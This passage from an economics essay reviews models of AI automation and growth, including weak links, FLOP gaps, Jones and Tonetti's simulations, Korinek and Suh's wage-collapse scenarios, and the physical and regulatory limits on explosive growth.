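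Ngo's point that people fill the gaps counts against this, because firms will pay for AI that does only part of a job. But Yudkowsky needs only the claim that AI can become dangerous before it makes everyone much richer, and Jones, an economist who expects slow growth, agrees with him about that. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that weak links, the tasks that hold back everything else, delay the benefits of AI but may bring the risks forward. Making the economy much more productive requires improving nearly every link in the chain, whereas breaking one link may be enough to do great damage. In his example, a criminal could use an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to attack the financial system.

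Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* measures takeoff by automation rather than output, as the time between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them. A takeoff can be extremely slow by this measure and still end abruptly. If the share of tasks AI can do rises by one percentage point a year, takeoff lasts 80 years, but it ends with output doubling in a year.

The time between AI automating the first 20% of tasks and automating all of them depends on how much more effective computing power full automation requires. Modellers call this ratio the "FLOP gap" (a FLOP is an arithmetic operation performed by a computer). If the ratio is 10,000 and effective computing power grows tenfold a year, the transition takes four years. A ratio of 100 would shorten this to two years.

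*GATE* (2025), a simulation model from the research institute Epoch AI, also ties automation to computing power, adjusted for better algorithms. It adds a feedback loop in which automation raises output and part of the extra output is invested in more computers. Later tasks could then be automated faster than early ones, making the end of the transition more abrupt than its beginning. The model also includes delays in building up capital and limits on energy, which could prevent this acceleration.

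### How much the weak links matter

Jones and Tonetti find much smaller effects from partial automation than in the simple example. Employers now pay about a third of GDP for mental work. They calculate that if machines did all of this work with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by only 18% with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, and by 50% with an elasticity of 0.5.

These figures differ from the simple example largely because of what displaced workers do. Jones and Tonetti hold the output of all other tasks constant in this calculation, so people who lose mental work add nothing elsewhere. In the simple example, everybody moves to the remaining tasks, and this movement produces the entire gain. If the displaced workers stayed at home instead, each remaining task would have as many people as before. Output would stay at its original level until machines took over the last task, then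 jump to whatever the machines could produce.

*GATE* lets users choose between two extremes, in which displaced workers either move smoothly to other tasks or leave the labour force for good. An economy in which people find it hard to change jobs would therefore gain less while automation is under way and have a sharper break at the end.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future with a model in which automation speeds up research and research brings more automation. In their slower version, machines keep improving at the rate they have in American business as a whole. Growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend.

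This version has three possible endings. In one, machines eventually do every task, and growth explodes. In another, people always keep the last 3% of tasks, and growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at their work. In the third, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. In this version, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. A gradual rise in automation could therefore end in a sudden break, and someone who studied growth figures until 2100 might be unable to tell whether it would.

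The faster version assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Economic growth then approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Even in this version, incomes become infinite only when machines take over the last tasks that limit output.

The numbers come from a March 2026 draft and have changed between versions. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes earlier ones, in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable after 2100. He attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to weak links, which economists regard as serious constraints. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a July blog post, cites 13% growth in 2040 for the fastest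 scenario. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume.

The whole argument for weak links depends on an elasticity below 1. Aghion and colleagues show that if the elasticity is exactly 1, output can become infinite in finite time before machines do everything, provided they help with research as well as production. Suppose machines do the same share f of both kinds of task. In a simple version of the model, growth then explodes if

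f/(1−f) > 1 − φ

where φ measures how existing knowledge affects the search for new ideas. If φ is zero, past discoveries neither help nor hinder, and the critical share is 50%. Jones and Tonetti use a φ of −2, which means that ideas get much harder to find, and the critical share is then 75%. This is the counterpart, for a whole economy, of the critical share in AI research.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' share of American tasks passed 75% some time between 2000 and 2023, and no explosion followed. This is some evidence against an elasticity of 1 between tasks, although machines may do a smaller share of research than of production, and the acceleration would be very slow just above the critical share. Jones and Tonetti also cite Alwyn Young's 2025 estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour. That is different from the elasticity between tasks, but both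 pieces of evidence suggest that scarce human work will keep mattering until late in the transition.

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the arguments on both sides and puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. It calls growth explosive if world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30% in a year. In the steady example, growth first passes that threshold when the automated share rises from 96% to 97%.

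One of their arguments does not depend on faster research. If AI can replace workers, the economy can build new ones, as in Hanson's world of uploads, and growth depends on how much each one costs. In an economy that saves 20% of its income, their formula gives growth above 30% when the hardware for an AI as productive as an average American worker costs less than about $15,000. Their estimate of the actual cost, based on hardware prices at the time and a guess at the brain's computing power, is also about $15,000, right at the threshold. That estimate assumes software as efficient as a human brain. The argument would be stronger if hardware prices halved, but it would fail if the software were less efficient.

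### A break in wages

Wages could collapse while output was still rising smoothly. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) study an economy in which machines take over tasks in order of complexity. At first people are scarce compared with machines, so each worker earns more than a machine that does the same amount of work. As fewer tasks remain that only people can do, some people eventually have to compete with machines for tasks that both can do. With K and L as before, this happens when the automated share of tasks reaches K/(K + L).

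In one of their examples, machines can do ten times as much work as people, so a worker's pay falls to that of an equivalent machine once machines do 10/11 of tasks, or about 91%. Wages rise ever faster until machines do about 80% of tasks. They start to fall at about 83%, and drop by roughly 85% by the time machines do 91%. If automation rose by one percentage point a year, this collapse would take about eight years, after decades in which automation had made workers richer. Anyone who used those decades to predict wages in the next one would be badly wrong. After the collapse, machines would still be unable to do nearly a tenth of all tasks.

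This example keeps the number of machines fixed. Investment adds machines, which makes workers scarce again and puts upward pressure on wages. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and investment, and they simulate four versions of it.

| Scenario | When machines can do every task | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Never | They rise roughly in line with output |
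| Baseline AGI | After 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | After 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Never | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the first scenario, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and output grows by about 2% a year. In the two AGI scenarios, growth settles at 18%. In the last scenario, machines take over many tasks very quickly and wages fall just as they would before full automation, but human work then regains its value because a long tail of difficult tasks remains. A collapse in wages therefore wouldn't prove that a singularity has arrived.

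### Full automation as the threshold

Growiec and Prettner (2026) argue in *The Economics of p(doom)* that the gradual rise in automation ends in a threshold event. They define transformative AI as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people, and call its arrival "the threshold moment for technological singularity". Until then, people and machines complement each other, so scarce human labour limits growth. Once machines can do all essential tasks in production and research, they become substitutes for people, and growth depends on how fast the economy can build computers and robots. They expect growth to rise towards 20 to 30% a year.

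Korinek and Suh's model casts doubt on the idea that the break would come when the last task is automated. In the model, people and machines become interchangeable for the next unit of work once machines can do 91% of tasks. Automating the other 9% then raises output only if somebody builds more machines. Automating the last task would mark a break only if investment had kept labor scarce relative to machines until then.

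The growth is also less abrupt than the word "singularity" suggests. Output doubles in about 4.2 years at 18% annual growth and in about 2.6 years at 30%, so neither rate would produce Christiano's one-year doubling.

Even the arrival at full automation might bring a modest change at first. If machines do all the work of production and research continues at its old pace, Aghion and colleagues find that output grows at the rate

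g + sA − d

where g is the rate of technical progress, s the share of output that people invest, A the yearly output from each dollar's worth of machines and d the rate at which machines wear out. With g = 2%, s = 20%, A = 0.5 and d = 5%, growth is 7% a year. If A then rises by 2% a year, growth takes about 35 years to reach 17%. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I explosion, in which growth rates rise without limit but output is finite on every date. The more dramatic Type II, with infinite output in finite time, requires automated research as well, and ideas must not get harder to find too quickly.

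Full automation, like the handover of the last human task in AI research, is a late marker for the start of a singularity, at least if workers change jobs easily. It marks the start much better if displaced workers cannot change jobs, because output then stays flat until the end of the automation process.

Some tasks may never be automated, because people want other people to do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. Whether these jobs hold back the economy depends on how heavily other work relies on them. Keeping human football players would not slow steel production. But if the law required a human judge for every commercial dispute, and disputes multiplied as the economy grew, the courts might eventually limit how much business people could do.

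In the simple example, reserving 1% of tasks for people caps output per worker at 100 times its original level, and reserving 5% caps it at 20 times. Even a twentyfold increase would transform human life, so nostalgic jobs could prevent infinite growth and still allow a singularity in von Neumann's sense. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these jobs would also keep wages rising.

Regulation could prevent the automation of many more tasks than nostalgia does. Erdil and Besiroglu take this possibility seriously, but they think blocking explosive growth would generally require lasting cooperation between countries that would each gain a lot by defecting. Growiec and Prettner similarly expect competition to push firms into handing decisions to AI even when they would prefer not to.

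If regulation did hold, it might create a clearer threshold than the technology would. Suppose machines could already do everything, and only the law reserved certain essential tasks for people. If a large country repealed that law, the repeal would have an exact date and be widely known. The causal test would be harder to pass, because the repeal's effect would depend on years of earlier progress in AI, and another country might have repealed a similar law a month later anyway.

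Physical limits cast doubt on the assumption that machines are unlimited. With zero elasticity of substitution between tasks and machines that can do the work of ten workforces, output per worker rises to 11 times its level without machines when they do 91% of tasks. It then stops rising, even if machines learn to do more tasks. For output to double as the share goes from 98% to 99%, the machines' capacity would have to grow from 49 workforces to 99 in a single year, which means roughly doubling the world's stock of computers and robots, along with the power stations to run them.

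Growiec and Prettner acknowledge such constraints but assume that investment can overcome them, so energy does not hold back growth. Aghion and colleagues are more doubtful. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but power stations have improved only modestly, because thermodynamics limits how much of a fuel's heat they can turn into work. Economic growth has not accelerated in that time. If growth is limited by the essential input that is hardest to improve, a superintelligence might be limited by energy or land, as people are.

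In Korinek and Suh's model, a fixed resource such as minerals eventually stops growth. When that resource accounts for 10% of income in their business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years workers earn no more than equivalent machines. Such a limit would not prevent an earlier surge, but the surge would end in a plateau.

Even without these obstacles, somebody would have to recognise the day of full automation. Since nobody can list every necessary task in advance, a company could announce full automation too early. If weak links strongly limit output, one overlooked task could hold back the growth that was supposed to confirm the announcement.
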